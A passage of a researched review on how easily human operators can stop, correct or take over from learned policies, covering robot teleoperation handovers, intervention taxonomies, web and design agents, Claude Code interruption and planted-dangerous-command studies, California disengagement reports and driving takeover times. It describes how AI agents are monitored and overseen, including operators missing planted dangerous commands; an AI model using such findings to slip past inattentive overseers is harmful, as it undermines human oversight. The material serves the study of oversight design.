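# Measuring how easily a human operator can take over from a learned policy mid-task

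## What does it mean for a policy to be easy to take over from?

A learned policy is a trained rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. Such policies steer cars, move robot arms and operate software for users. Many are supervised by an operator, a person who can stop, correct or replace the policy during the task. Intervenability is how easily and effectively the operator can do so. It matters most in tasks that can't simply be restarted, such as landing an aircraft or carrying something heavy.

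In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues trace the term "shared control" to the early 1970s and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where engineers wanted to combine an operator's inputs with a space robot's own routines. They distinguish it from traded control, in which the human and machine take turns. Both are still used, often in the same machine.

Suppose a policy controls a robot arm and its five-fingered hand, which is holding a power drill with one finger on the trigger. The operator wears gloves that track her fingers, and she presses a foot pedal to take over. If her hand is relaxed when she presses the pedal and the system copies its pose, the robot's fingers open and the drill falls, even if the policy's grasp was sound. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this a gesture jump in *Hand-in-the-Loop*. They built a rig of this kind with two arms and two hands.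 A drill was one of their test objects, and they sorted the drill trials by whether the grasp held, the trigger finger loosened or the tool dropped.

The operator can intervene in three ways. She can stop the arm, make a partial correction (such as nudging the wrist left while the policy keeps its grip), or take over, after which every command to the arm and fingers comes from her. The handover is the transfer of control to her, and the handback is its return to the policy. Any of the three interventions can be unsafe. For example, a stop that cuts power to the fingers drops the drill, just as a clumsy takeover does.

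### A temporary change

The fullest account of intervenability comes from human-computer interaction research. In *Intervention User Interfaces*, Schmidt and Herrmann (2017) defined an intervention as something a user does while an automated system is running that diverts it from its predefined behaviour. They had in mind systems that need no input most of the time. Someone parking an ordinary car checks and corrects its course every 100 to 500 milliseconds, whereas someone with a parking assistant picks a space and starts the procedure. An intervention temporarily returns the user to finer control.

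"For a while" became the core of the idea. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, makes the time limit the one feature that all interventions share: after a certain period or event the automation resumes, and the user can see that it has. He reserves the word "intervenability" for systems whose interface brings together all the ways of observing and acting that a successful intervention needs. A single override knob does not qualify. (Data-protection lawyers use the same word for something else. As Herrmann, Schmidt and Degeling, in *From Interaction to Intervention*, explain, it there covers a person's rights to withdraw consent, contest an automated decision or have data deleted. There is also a mathematical measure under that name for classifiers.)

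Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they require. The examples below are the ones he gives for real-time systems. He also gives a parallel set for systems that decide case by case, such as warehouse ordering.

| Level | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the automation for a set time or until the situation changes | Automatic parking pauses while a group of children passes |
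| 2 | Takes over detailed control | The driver steers until the car has passed a construction site |
| 3 | Temporarily changes data, thresholds or rules | The car slows down through a scenic landscape |
| 4 | Makes such a change in order to explore its effects | A householder raises an alarm threshold on the heating to see whether the alarm was needed |
| 5 | Makes a change that applies to a future period | The garden gets less water for some days |
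| 6 | Influences several processes and allows for side effects between them | Several appliances wait until the sun is back |

This ranking puts taking over the drill in mid-grasp at level 2, among the less demanding interventions, because Herrmann judges effort chiefly by how far ahead the user must plan and how much she must revise that plan as results come in. Catching a slipping drill takes hardly any planning, but it does take speed and dexterity, which the taxonomy leaves out. Herrmann also derived the levels from a psychological theory of action, not from data. The levels are a good catalogue of what an operator might want to do, but not a scale of how hard a takeover is.

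Unlike an emergency stop, which ends the process, an intervention has a time limit. Restarting can be slow and costly, so people hesitate to use a stop and let a process continue even when they doubt it. Herrmann illustrates the opposite failure with the automatic brake in lorries. Cars joining a motorway cut in close and trigger unwanted braking, so some drivers switch the assistant off and occasionally forget to switch it on again. A button that suspended the assistant for a preset time would remove that risk. On the drill task, the equivalent is a pause that holds the grip and leaves the policy ready to continue.

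Reconfiguration, unlike intervention, has a lasting effect. In Herrmann's example of an office coffee machine, using a knob to add water to one cup is an intervention, while using one to alter every later cup is a reconfiguration. Herrmann takes frequent interventions of the same kind as a sign that somebody should reconfigure the system. With learned policies, an intervention can also contribute to reconfiguration. Li and colleagues recorded their operators' corrections and then used them to fine-tune the policy, so a nudge that lasted a second also helped to change the robot's later behaviour. The nudge and the retraining are still separate acts, and a system can be good at accepting nudges without gaining anything from retraining.

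### States, policies and a switch

At each time step, the world is in some state *s*, which includes where the arm is, how the fingers press on the drill, and which screws are already in. The policy, π, turns sensor readings of that state into an action. The operator also has a policy, *h*, in that a given person with a given view of the scene tends to act in a particular way. Actions come from π until a switching time *t*, and from then on they come from *h* through an interface. The operator therefore starts from the state the policy has left at time *t*. In a partial correction there is no clean switch, because both policies shape the action at once.

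Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, build a fuller model on this pattern. They add a variable that records who holds control, a cost for each switch, and a probability *p* that the operator really does step in when the automation has not asked her to. The model then yields a rule for when stepping in is worthwhile. Let *A* be the expected future cost if the automation keeps control, *B* the expected future cost if the operator has it, and *c* the cost of switching. An attempt to override leads to *B* with probability *p* and leaves things at *A* otherwise, so its expected cost is

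*pB* + (1 − *p*)*A* + *c*.

This is lower than *A* exactly when *A* − *B* > *c*/*p*. Suppose the penalty for switching, *c*, is 2 units. An override is then worthwhile only if human control is better by more than 2.5 units for an alert operator with *p* = 0.8, or by more than 10 units for a tired one with *p* = 0.2. Banik and Hovakimyan conclude that designers can change *p* through alerts, workload and the operator's trust in the system.

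The model's switching cost represents mental load, shifts of attention and the risk of the transition itself. The designer has to set this cost in advance, so the model is useful once the cost is known but doesn't provide a way to measure it. Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a task of holding a quadrotor drone at a set altitude, and left fitting *p* to real operators for future work.

### Four things that shape the outcome

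The outcome of a takeover depends on the policy, the interface, the operator and the moment of the switch. Studies often let several of these vary together, which makes it hard to tell from the results how much any one of them matters.

The drill shows how much the interface can matter. Direct teleoperation sends the operator's absolute hand pose to the robot. Li and colleagues' method sends only the change in her fingertip positions since she stepped in, so if she keeps still, the robot's fingers do too. This reduced the jump in commands at the switch by 99.8% compared with direct teleoperation. The gain came from how the system translated her hand movements and required no retraining of the policy. Someone comparing two policies, each with a different one of these interfaces, might have attributed to the policies a difference caused by the glove software.

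What counts as a takeover can depend on the interface. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares two ways of sharing a car's steering. In one, a takeover happens when the driver turns the wheel hard enough to disengage the automation. In the other, which never fully hands over the wheel, the researchers count a takeover each time a signal of conflict between driver and automation rises from zero. They expected more takeovers with the second interface, but part of any difference would come from the different counting rules.

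Operators differ in skill, alertness and trust, but experiments test few of them. Li and colleagues measured the command jump with two operators, which is not unusual. Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 robotics papers on shared control from 2020 to 2024 and found that 41 had fewer than two participants, which typically meant no formal user study. Among studies with more than two, the median was ten. With so few people, one unusually skilled operator can make a policy look easy to take over from.

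The effect of a takeover depends on when it happens, because the state changes from one second to the next. A gesture jump does no harm before the robot's fingers close, because there is nothing to drop, but once the drill bit is turning in a screw, the same jump can strip the thread or twist the tool out of the hand. An average over randomly chosen moments will hide this difference if the robot spends most of the task reaching, when a jump is harmless.

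The policy itself also affects how easy it is to take over. One policy might hold a drill in a firm grip that a human hand can copy, while another might balance it between two fingers with rapid small adjustments that no person could continue. To isolate this difference, an experimenter has to change the policy while keeping the interface, the operators and the moment of takeover fixed. The moment is hard to fix because policies work at different speeds. Ten seconds into the task, a fast policy may already be drilling while a slow one is still reaching, so handing over control at ten seconds compares two different situations. Handing over at the same stage of the task avoids this, but it ignores any advantage a policy gains by reaching the dangerous stage later or passing through it more quickly.

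### Why success is not enough

Three quantities describe the policy's contribution to how easy a takeover is. Recovery is how well the operator can be expected to complete the task from the state in which the policy left it. State legibility is how quickly and correctly she can tell what has been done, what is happening and what remains. The third is whether the policy responds to a partial correction by incorporating it and continuing sensibly, by counteracting it, or by failing to continue the task coherently.

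A policy's success rate when it runs alone implies none of these, because nobody steps in during those runs. The two-finger balancing act may succeed every time and still be impossible for a person to take over. A row of finished screws does not show whether someone who looked up halfway through could have told the tightened ones from the loose. Two policies that behave identically when left alone can react in opposite ways to the same corrective push. Conversely, a mediocre policy that works slowly, in plain view and with a secure grip may be very easy to take over from.

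ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification, similarly distinguishes success from safety. A system can operate as specified while in an unsafe state, and it can fail while in a safe one, like a credit-scoring system that wrongly blocks a loan. According to the specification, controllability depends on whether the system can represent its state to whoever controls it and whether it can accept and carry out that person's instructions. These conditions are similar to legibility and response to corrections. Recovery requires more, because an arm can display its state accurately, obey every command and still have left the operator with a drill she cannot save.

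### No common yardstick

No standard measure appears to combine the three quantities. Driving research has come closest, with several composite scores. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) lists a Takeover Controllability rating, a Takeover Performance Score and a Takeover Performance Index, all meant to overcome the limits of any single number. But researchers still lack an agreed criterion for takeover outcomes, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of the driving literature. In robotics, Hagenow and colleagues found many task-specific metrics and no unified benchmark.

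ISO/IEC's draft *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) extends the 2024 specification. In August 2026, the German standards body DIN published a draft European standard on human oversight as part of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and kept it open for public comment until 7 October 2026. The European draft has separate headings for the time available to react and for functions that let a person disregard, override or reverse an output or bring the system to a safe state, but its table of contents has no heading for a combined measure.

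Herrmann considers intervenability hard to study empirically because complete intervention interfaces do not yet exist, and because interventions respond to rare problems that nobody can anticipate or reproduce on demand in a laboratory. The narrower question of takeover is easier to study, since an experimenter can choose *t* and tell the operator to press the pedal. But such a trial cannot recreate the operator's own judgement that something is going wrong, which determines when takeovers happen in ordinary use.

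## Does a low rate of interventions mean that takeover is easy?

Logs from ordinary use record the operator's own decisions to step in, which are easy to count. Intervention counts are therefore the figures that researchers, companies and regulators publish most often. A low count is hard to interpret, though. The policy may rarely have needed help, but the operator may also have been inattentive, or have found stepping in so awkward that she put up with the mistakes.

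### What the counts contain

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, define four of these counts exactly. They asked 20 people each to complete 20 web tasks with an AI agent in the browser. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and each participant chose the other ten. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, highlighted each click or entry before making it, and the user could pause it or take over at any time. The 400 resulting records form the CowCorpus dataset.

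An intervention event is an unbroken run of steps by the user. Let *E* be the number of events, *H* the number of human steps and *A* the number of agent steps across all of one user's tasks. Suppose an agent is buying a train ticket. The agent takes steps 1 to 3, the user corrects the travel date at step 4, the agent takes steps 5 to 8, and the user enters her card number at step 9 and confirms the purchase at step 10. For this task, *E* = 2, *H* = 3 and *A* = 7.

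| Measure | Formula | Train ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention frequency | *E* / (*A* + *H*) | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| Intervention intensity | *H* / *A* | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 |
| Position in the task | Mean of *t*/*T* over all human steps, where *t* is the step's number and *T* the length of its task | (0.4 + 0.9 + 1.0)/3 ≈ 0.77 |
| Handback rate | Events after which the agent takes at least one more step, divided by *E* | 1/2 = 0.50 |
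| Human intervention rate | *H* / (*A* + *H*) | 3/10 = 0.30 |

The last measure comes from robot learning and is simply the share of steps under human control.

The handback rate counts the payment as a failure to return control, although the agent had nothing left to do. More importantly, none of the five measures depends on time or effort. The numbers would be the same whether correcting the date took two seconds or two minutes of puzzling over what the agent had already entered. A user who gave up after step 3 and closed the browser would score zero on frequency, intensity and human intervention rate, as would a user who didn't intervene because they were happy with the agent. CowCorpus may also lack some of the most awkward takeovers, because participants could attempt a task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit.

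Even the amount of human activity in CowCorpus is uncertain. The paper's text reports 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps, but its table of averages lists 1.6 human steps per standard task and 0.9 per free-form task, or about 500 over 400 tasks. The lower total fits better with the intensities in the same table, which are about 22% and 16%, because 1,476 human steps would imply 54%.

### The same agent, different users

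Guo and colleagues clustered their participants into four groups using the four measures. "Takeover" users intervened rarely and late, and tended to finish the task themselves. "Hands-on" users intervened often and alternated with the agent. "Collaborative" users made short, earlier interventions and consistently handed control back. "Hands-off" users did not intervene. Twenty people is a small sample for four groups, but everyone used the same agent and interface, and half of the tasks were identical, so much of the variation in the counts must come from the users.

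Users also intervened for different reasons. Some corrected an error or got the agent out of a loop. Others added a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, that they had not thought to mention until they saw the agent choosing. Some took over before anything had gone wrong, to prevent a mistake they could not undo.

The researchers then trained models to predict, step by step, when a user would intervene. The best, a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 27B, was right on 85.3% of test steps. Always predicting "no intervention" gives the same accuracy, because people intervened on only 37 of the 251 test steps. The model correctly predicted 8 of those 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms. The improvement of 61.4 to 63.4% that the paper reports is in percentage points over the same models before training, which did far worse than always predicting "no intervention". On a score that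 rewards exact timing and penalises early false alarms, Gemma reached 0.303, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet at 0.293.

In a follow-up user study, sixteen participants used an agent that asked for input only when a trained model predicted an intervention. They rated it 36.8% higher on average than an earlier group had rated the original agent. Only four of the sixteen had used both agents, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gain. The study was also mainly about improving when the agent asks for input. Of its six questions, the closest to ease of takeover was whether the effort of intervening had been justified.

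### Interventions that never happen

Difficulty can lower the number of interventions by discouraging people from trying. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports this from a study of ten professional designers, who worked in Figma, a design program, with an agent whose steps appeared one by one on a shared canvas. Seeing the work in progress gave the designers ideas about when to step in, but the agent's software did not separate their edits from its own and sometimes reverted or misread them. Designers who experienced this avoided intervening while the agent was running, so a log of interventions would not distinguish them from satisfied users.

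The researchers then built a second agent, CLEO, that tracked who had changed what and revised its plan accordingly. Twelve designers used it for 255 turns, where a turn is one run of the agent in response to a request. They worked on the canvas alongside it in 33.73% of turns, gave it new spoken instructions in 26.67%, and stopped the run in 7.06% (18 turns).

Interviews about the recordings helped explain these choices. Some designers ended the run because they were unsure how to intervene, and others because they thought the agent incapable of the task, so the 18 stops don't all reflect poor intervenability. Other designers noticed a problem but did nothing, because they did not yet know what the agent could do and wanted to see how it coped. Those whose own work demanded full concentration left the agent alone.

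This study is small and covers one kind of work, so we can't use it to estimate how common suppressed interventions are. But it shows that combining stops, corrections and takeovers into one count loses information. If a designer ends the run because she can't find a way to fix one button, the log contains one intervention, the same as if she had fixed the button in a second and let the agent continue.

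### Making interventions rarer

Robot learning researchers often aim to lower the intervention rate, which is a different goal from making each intervention easier. An operator's correction demonstrates what to do in the kind of state where the policy failed, so training on it should reduce the need for later corrections. Some methods also treat the start of an intervention as a negative reward.

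*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) automates the decision of who controls a two-armed robot. A monitor compares the camera images and the policy's proposed movements with a memory of successful runs. After two poor matches in a row, it hands control to the operator. While she works, the policy keeps proposing movements in the background, and it regains control once they match the memory again. The next round of training uses her corrections from successful runs.

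After two rounds, average success on seven tasks had risen from 30.9% to 80.0% with automatic switching, compared with 68.6% when an operator decided when to switch. Automatic switching also took less of the operator's time, averaging 122.9 seconds per task against 179.9. Tang and Zhi attribute this partly to people keeping control after the recovery is complete. The time saved therefore largely reflects when control goes back to the policy, and is little indication of how hard the operator worked while she had it.

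Their hardware probably does make takeover easier. The operator steers with a pair of "leader" arms, which move in step with the robot while the policy controls it. When she takes over, the leader arms already match the robot's pose, which avoids the kind of jump that threatened the drill. But Tang and Zhi did not test the robot without this alignment, so its benefit is unknown.

The number of handovers may depend very little on the policy. One study tested a single fixed policy on a box-opening task under several monitors, with ten undisturbed runs for each. The study's own monitor made no unnecessary handovers to the operator. LazyDAgger, an older monitor, made unnecessary handovers in eight of its ten runs, and another monitor, RND-DAgger, did so in nine.

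Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) report an even more striking reduction in *UniIntervene++*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves through trial, error and reward, to train a robot arm on five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. The human intervention rate during training was 54.03% with HIL-SERL, an existing method that relies on a person for routine corrections, and 0.77% with their method. Their method also had a higher final success rate, at 89.67% against 83.67%.

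Interventions of all kinds still took up 56.04% of training steps. Human effort fell mainly because software carried out nearly all of them. One automatic helper steered the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and another ran a scripted plan that could, for example, reopen the gripper and retry a failed grasp.

The policy also improved during training. On a ring-moving task, its share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51%, and its success rate without help rose from zero to 88.33%. That improvement may be what matters most to anyone paying operators by the hour, but it isn't evidence of how easily they can take over. On towel folding, the human intervention rate was 0.00%, so there were few if any takeovers to assess.

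### Cars and coding agents

The longest-running official count comes from California. Since 2014, the state has required companies that test automated vehicles to report disengagements, in which a safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles announced the figures for December 2024 to November 2025 in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) and warned that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. The reports also leave out vehicles operating under deployment permits, which companies need for commercial service.

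Changes in a single company's rate are also hard to interpret. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group critical of the industry, calculated from these data that Nuro drove 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024. Worse software, harder routes or more cautious safety drivers could explain the fall. The California Code of Regulations required companies to state whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated each disengagement. This helps to separate requests by the system from decisions by the driver, but it does not show how smoothly the driver took over.

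California has now dropped disengagement reporting, which, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because it included precautionary and routine switches to manual control. The criticism is sound, although the industry had lobbied against expanding the reporting. Counting precautionary takeovers gives companies a reason to discourage them. The rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) focus instead on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. These are better measures of how the vehicle performs, but not of how easily a person can take over from it.

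For coding agents, the most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of its agent Claude Code. Users with around ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. The more experienced users also let the agent run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so have less need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, the higher rate reflects a different, perhaps more skilled, style of supervision.

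Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff seem to have intervened less because the policy had improved. Users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and had received enough help to continue alone in 7%.

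### Three causes of the same count

Different causes can produce identical intervention counts, as Banik and Hovakimyan's threshold for a worthwhile override shows. The threshold is *c*/*p*, the cost of switching divided by the chance that the operator actually steps in. Suppose a weak policy gets into trouble 20 times, and a person would do better by 20 units in 5 of these cases and by 12 units in the other 15. A good policy gets into trouble only 5 times, and a person would do better by 12 units each time. With either policy, the operator has one chance to override each time and tries whenever it is worthwhile.

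| Situation | *c* | *p* | *c*/*p* | Worthwhile overrides | Expected overrides | Troubles left to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good policy, alert operator, cheap takeover | 2 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Weak policy, inattentive operator, cheap takeover | 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Weak policy, alert operator, costly takeover | 12 | 0.8 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 16 |

A log would show about four overrides in every case. Only the last column distinguishes the good policy from the others, and filling it in requires knowing when somebody should have intervened.

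An experimenter can test whether a low intervention rate reflects justified trust by planting a problem that the operator should catch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Refusing takes almost no effort, so effort can hardly explain the misses, and the decline suggests fading attention. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, real users approve 97% of permission requests, and without the planted commands nobody could tell how much of that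 approval was justified trust.

When the experimenter plants a fault, she decides how often the policy needs help, so a low intervention rate can't be explained by the policy rarely needing it. The low rate could still mean that operators didn't notice the fault, or that they noticed but found it too hard to act. Telling these apart requires a trial in which the system alerts the operator and the experimenter times her response.

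## How long do people need to regain control, and how well do they then perform?

Researchers who study automated driving have run well over a hundred experiments of this kind. Typically, a participant in a simulator reads or plays a game while the car steers itself along a motorway. An alarm then signals the participant to take over, and a computer records how they use the wheel and pedals. Most of the experiments concern conditional automation (Level 3 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering body), in which the driver may ignore the road but must take over on request. At Level 2, the driver must keep watching the road. In these experiments the driver is the operator and the automated driving system is the policy, although it need not be a learned one.

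### Touching the wheel and using it

Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate control input. The time budget runs from the same request to the point where the automation can no longer handle the situation, such as roadworks blocking the lane. The takeover buffer is the time budget minus the takeover time. If a car travelling at 30 metres per second issues the request 210 metres before the roadworks, the budget is 7 seconds, and a driver who brakes after 3 seconds has a buffer of 4 seconds. At 20 metres per second, a request at the same distance would give a budget of 10.5 seconds.

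Researchers disagree about when a takeover time ends. An ISO technical report puts the end at the start of manual driving, which some take to mean a hand back on the wheel and others the first meaningful steering or braking. Liang, Calvert and van Lint count only meaningful input in their review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. Input usually counts as meaningful once the steering angle exceeds 2 degrees or the brake pedal is more than 10% of the way down.

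The choice of measure matters because distraction can make drivers brake later without making them slower to put a hand on the wheel. *What determines the take-over time?* (Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, 2015) analysed 89 drivers in a Daimler simulator. The drivers typed text or searched the web on the car's central screen until the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a broken-down car. Passing traffic blocked the other lane, so only braking could prevent a collision.

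The researchers sorted the drivers by where they had looked in the minute before the alarm. The longest look away from the road averaged 44 seconds in the most distracted group and 9 seconds in the least distracted. All groups touched the wheel equally soon, after 1.14 seconds on average. But the most distracted drivers braked after 2.31 seconds and the least distracted after 1.63, and 45% of the most distracted crashed, compared with 15% of the least distracted. A study that measured only the time to first touch would have missed these differences. Each driver chose how often to look up, so a generally careless style may explain part of the gap between the groups.

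Zeeb and colleagues' explanation is that reaching for the wheel is almost a reflex, while working out what is happening on the road takes longer and happens at the same time. In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath timed more of these steps. They tested 60 people aged 20 to 76, some of whom were playing Tetris on a tablet when the alarm sounded. The times below are how long it took for 90% of highly distracted drivers to complete each step.

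| Step | Seconds after the request |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 |
| First look at a mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 |

The same takeover lasted 4 seconds or 15, depending on the endpoint. Kuehn and colleagues treat the mirror and speedometer checks as a sign that the driver has begun to understand the traffic. Automation accounts for only part of the 12 to 15 seconds, because people who had been driving manually throughout, and heard a warning at the same point, also took time to make these checks. The distracted drivers took up to 5 seconds longer than they did.

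### From one second to twenty-five

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, but the individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of this range comes from differences in what the drivers had to do. In one experiment, people who had to brake when they saw a red stop sign averaged 0.87 seconds. The 19.79-second average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

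In experiments that compared a long time budget with a short one, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer to take over when they had the long budget. Zhang and colleagues draw on an older distinction between a driver's ability to respond quickly and her motivation to do so. A driver with time to spare may check her mirrors and adjust her seat before touching the controls. A longer takeover time can therefore indicate a more careful takeover, so they conclude that designers should not necessarily aim for a low average.

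Other differences are more informative about ability. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to takeover time, whereas a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29. Drivers were a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. This practice effect probably lowers the published average times, since 92 of the 129 experiments tested the same people in more than one condition. Age had no consistent effect, even though several experiments compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers react more slowly in simple laboratory tests, but they may compensate by taking over promptly even when they don't have to.

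In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over without urgency during ordinary motorway driving at 70 mph, sometimes while the drivers were busy with another task. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Because nobody needed to hurry, the 25.7 seconds shows how long some people will take if the system lets them, not how quickly the slowest driver could have responded. Eriksson warned that a 7-second lead time taken from emergency studies could make drivers swerve or brake harshly during routine handovers.

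Nearly all of these times come from simulators. Liang and colleagues contrast Zhang and colleagues' mean of 2.72 seconds with data from four vehicle manufacturers, covering 1,143 takeovers in real cars. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, with an overall mean of 1.14 seconds. People may well react faster on a real road, where a crash would hurt them, but differences in attention may also explain part of the gap. If the manufacturers' drivers were watching the road, as people testing prototypes usually do, they were readier to take over than a simulator participant absorbed in a game.

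Five of Zhang and colleagues' 129 experiments used real cars, so the comparison also isn't purely between simulators and roads. Because five were too few to analyze separately, Zhang and colleagues grouped them with the most realistic simulators. They found that realism had no significant effect on takeover time. They suggest that takeover times measured in simulators may be inaccurate and still show correctly which conditions slow people down.

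Real cars can also give much less warning than the experiments do. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two cars in situations that their lane-keeping could not handle. One car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Even the shortest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' collection, 0.69 seconds, is longer than either warning, so a driver could stay in the lane only by noticing the problem before the request.

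### After the first input

Drivers are usually counted as having taken over once they brake or turn the wheel, but at that point they are not yet driving normally. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake and then did nothing else to avoid a collision.

Zeeb and colleagues studied this later phase in a second simulator experiment, published in 2016. Their 79 participants wrote an email, read the news, watched a video or had no extra task. On a bend with faded lane markings, the car prompted them to take over, and as soon as the automation switched off, a gust of wind pushed the car to the left for 10 seconds. The distracted drivers got their hands back on the wheel as quickly as the others, but over those 10 seconds the news readers strayed an average of 28 cm from the centre of the lane and the video watchers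 29 cm, compared with 20 cm for drivers without a task.

The experiment shows that distracted drivers can take the wheel as quickly as undistracted ones and still steer worse afterward, though the difference of 8 or 9 cm is small and nobody crashed. The group without a task had only 11 people, so the experiment could detect only large effects. The email writers showed no significant deficit, although participants rated email the most distracting of the three tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't establish which distractions are worst.

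Estimates of how long steering stays worse after a takeover depend on how researchers define recovery. Merat, Jamson and Lai (2014) report in *Transition to manual* that drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. The automation switched off at regular intervals in one condition, and after the driver had looked away from the road for some time in the other. Steering was steadier in the regular condition from about 10 seconds after the switch, but drivers took about the same time to stabilise in both conditions.

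Melnicuk, Thompson and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Cognitive Load on Drivers’ State and Task Performance*, questioned how Merat and colleagues had found their stabilisation time. They argued that the data seemed to level off when plotted, but no statistical test confirmed when. They proposed a more mechanical rule. They averaged each measure second by second after the takeover, then fitted a straight line to the early part of the curve, adding one second of data at a time. A straight line fits well while the measure rises or falls steadily and fits worse once it levels off, so they took the moment of best fit as the stabilisation time.

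They applied the rule to 38 drivers who had played a memory game while the car drove itself. The game showed a series of digits, and the driver had to repeat the current digit in the easiest version, the previous one in the middle version and the one before that in the hardest. On the motorway, the drivers' average position in the lane took 13 seconds to settle after the easiest version, 17 after the middle one and 22 after the hardest.

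These times start at the end of a 10-second countdown, so the slowest figure corresponds to 32 seconds after the first warning. They also depend on what is measured. Variability in lane position settled within 10 seconds even after the hardest game, while speed and distance to the car ahead had not settled when the recording ended after a minute. Variability levelled off at 0.3 to 0.5 metres, compared with the 0.2 to 0.3 metres that Melnicuk and colleagues give as typical of normal driving, so a measure can settle without returning to normal. The average lane position, which took longest to settle, differed by only about 3 cm between the easiest and hardest games, a difference the researchers did not consider a safety problem.

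Regaining stable control of the car appears to take several times as long as making the first input. An operator who responds in 3 seconds may still be driving poorly 10 seconds later.

### What counts as a good takeover

Three measures of takeover quality are especially common. Time to collision is the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing that gap, and researchers record its minimum during the takeover. Lane deviation is the car's distance from the centre of the lane, usually reported as an average or a standard deviation. Peak acceleration measures the hardest braking or the sharpest swerve. A good takeover presumably has a long minimum time to collision, little lane deviation and low peak acceleration.

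These aims can conflict. Suppose a driver takes over 50 metres behind a car that is travelling 10 metres per second slower than hers, so the time to collision is 5 seconds. If she brakes at 8 metres per second squared, close to an emergency stop, the time to collision never falls below 5 seconds. If she brakes gently, at 1.2 metres per second squared, it falls to 3.7 seconds, and she matches the other car's speed with about 8 metres to spare. The harder braking scores better on minimum time to collision but worse on peak acceleration, and a driver close behind her would probably prefer the gentle braking.

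Liang and colleagues report that Gold and colleagues (2016) treated a long minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover, but Radlmayr and colleagues (2018) objected that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly. Lane deviation is a reasonable measure when the driver only has to stay in her lane, but it counts against her when the safest response is to steer around an obstacle.

Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of takeover outcomes in the literature, including heart rate, self-reported workload and changes in speed or heading. Some studies treat the time to put hands on the wheel as the takeover time, and others treat it as an outcome. Two studies of the same warning can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they measured different things.

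A composite score would not remove the disagreement, because somebody has to decide how many centimetres of drift count as much as one unit of harder braking. Liang and colleagues suggest basing the weights on design goals or participants' preferences. Passengers, drivers and traffic engineers could reasonably choose different weights, and the right weights also depend on the situation. For example, a violent swerve may be the best available response to a stationary lorry but a bad one to a routine takeover request on an empty road.

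### How much time to allow

A fixed time budget has to suit every driver and every situation. Experiments often use 7 seconds, but in some of them drivers still had a poor grasp of the traffic. Liang and colleagues propose that the car instead predict how long each driver will take in the current situation, then add a buffer. The prediction could use the driver's hand position and gaze direction, and the density of traffic.

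To estimate the buffer, they took ten experiments whose authors had recommended a time budget and reported takeover times. The takeover times averaged 2.65 seconds, and 6.00 seconds of the recommended budget remained:

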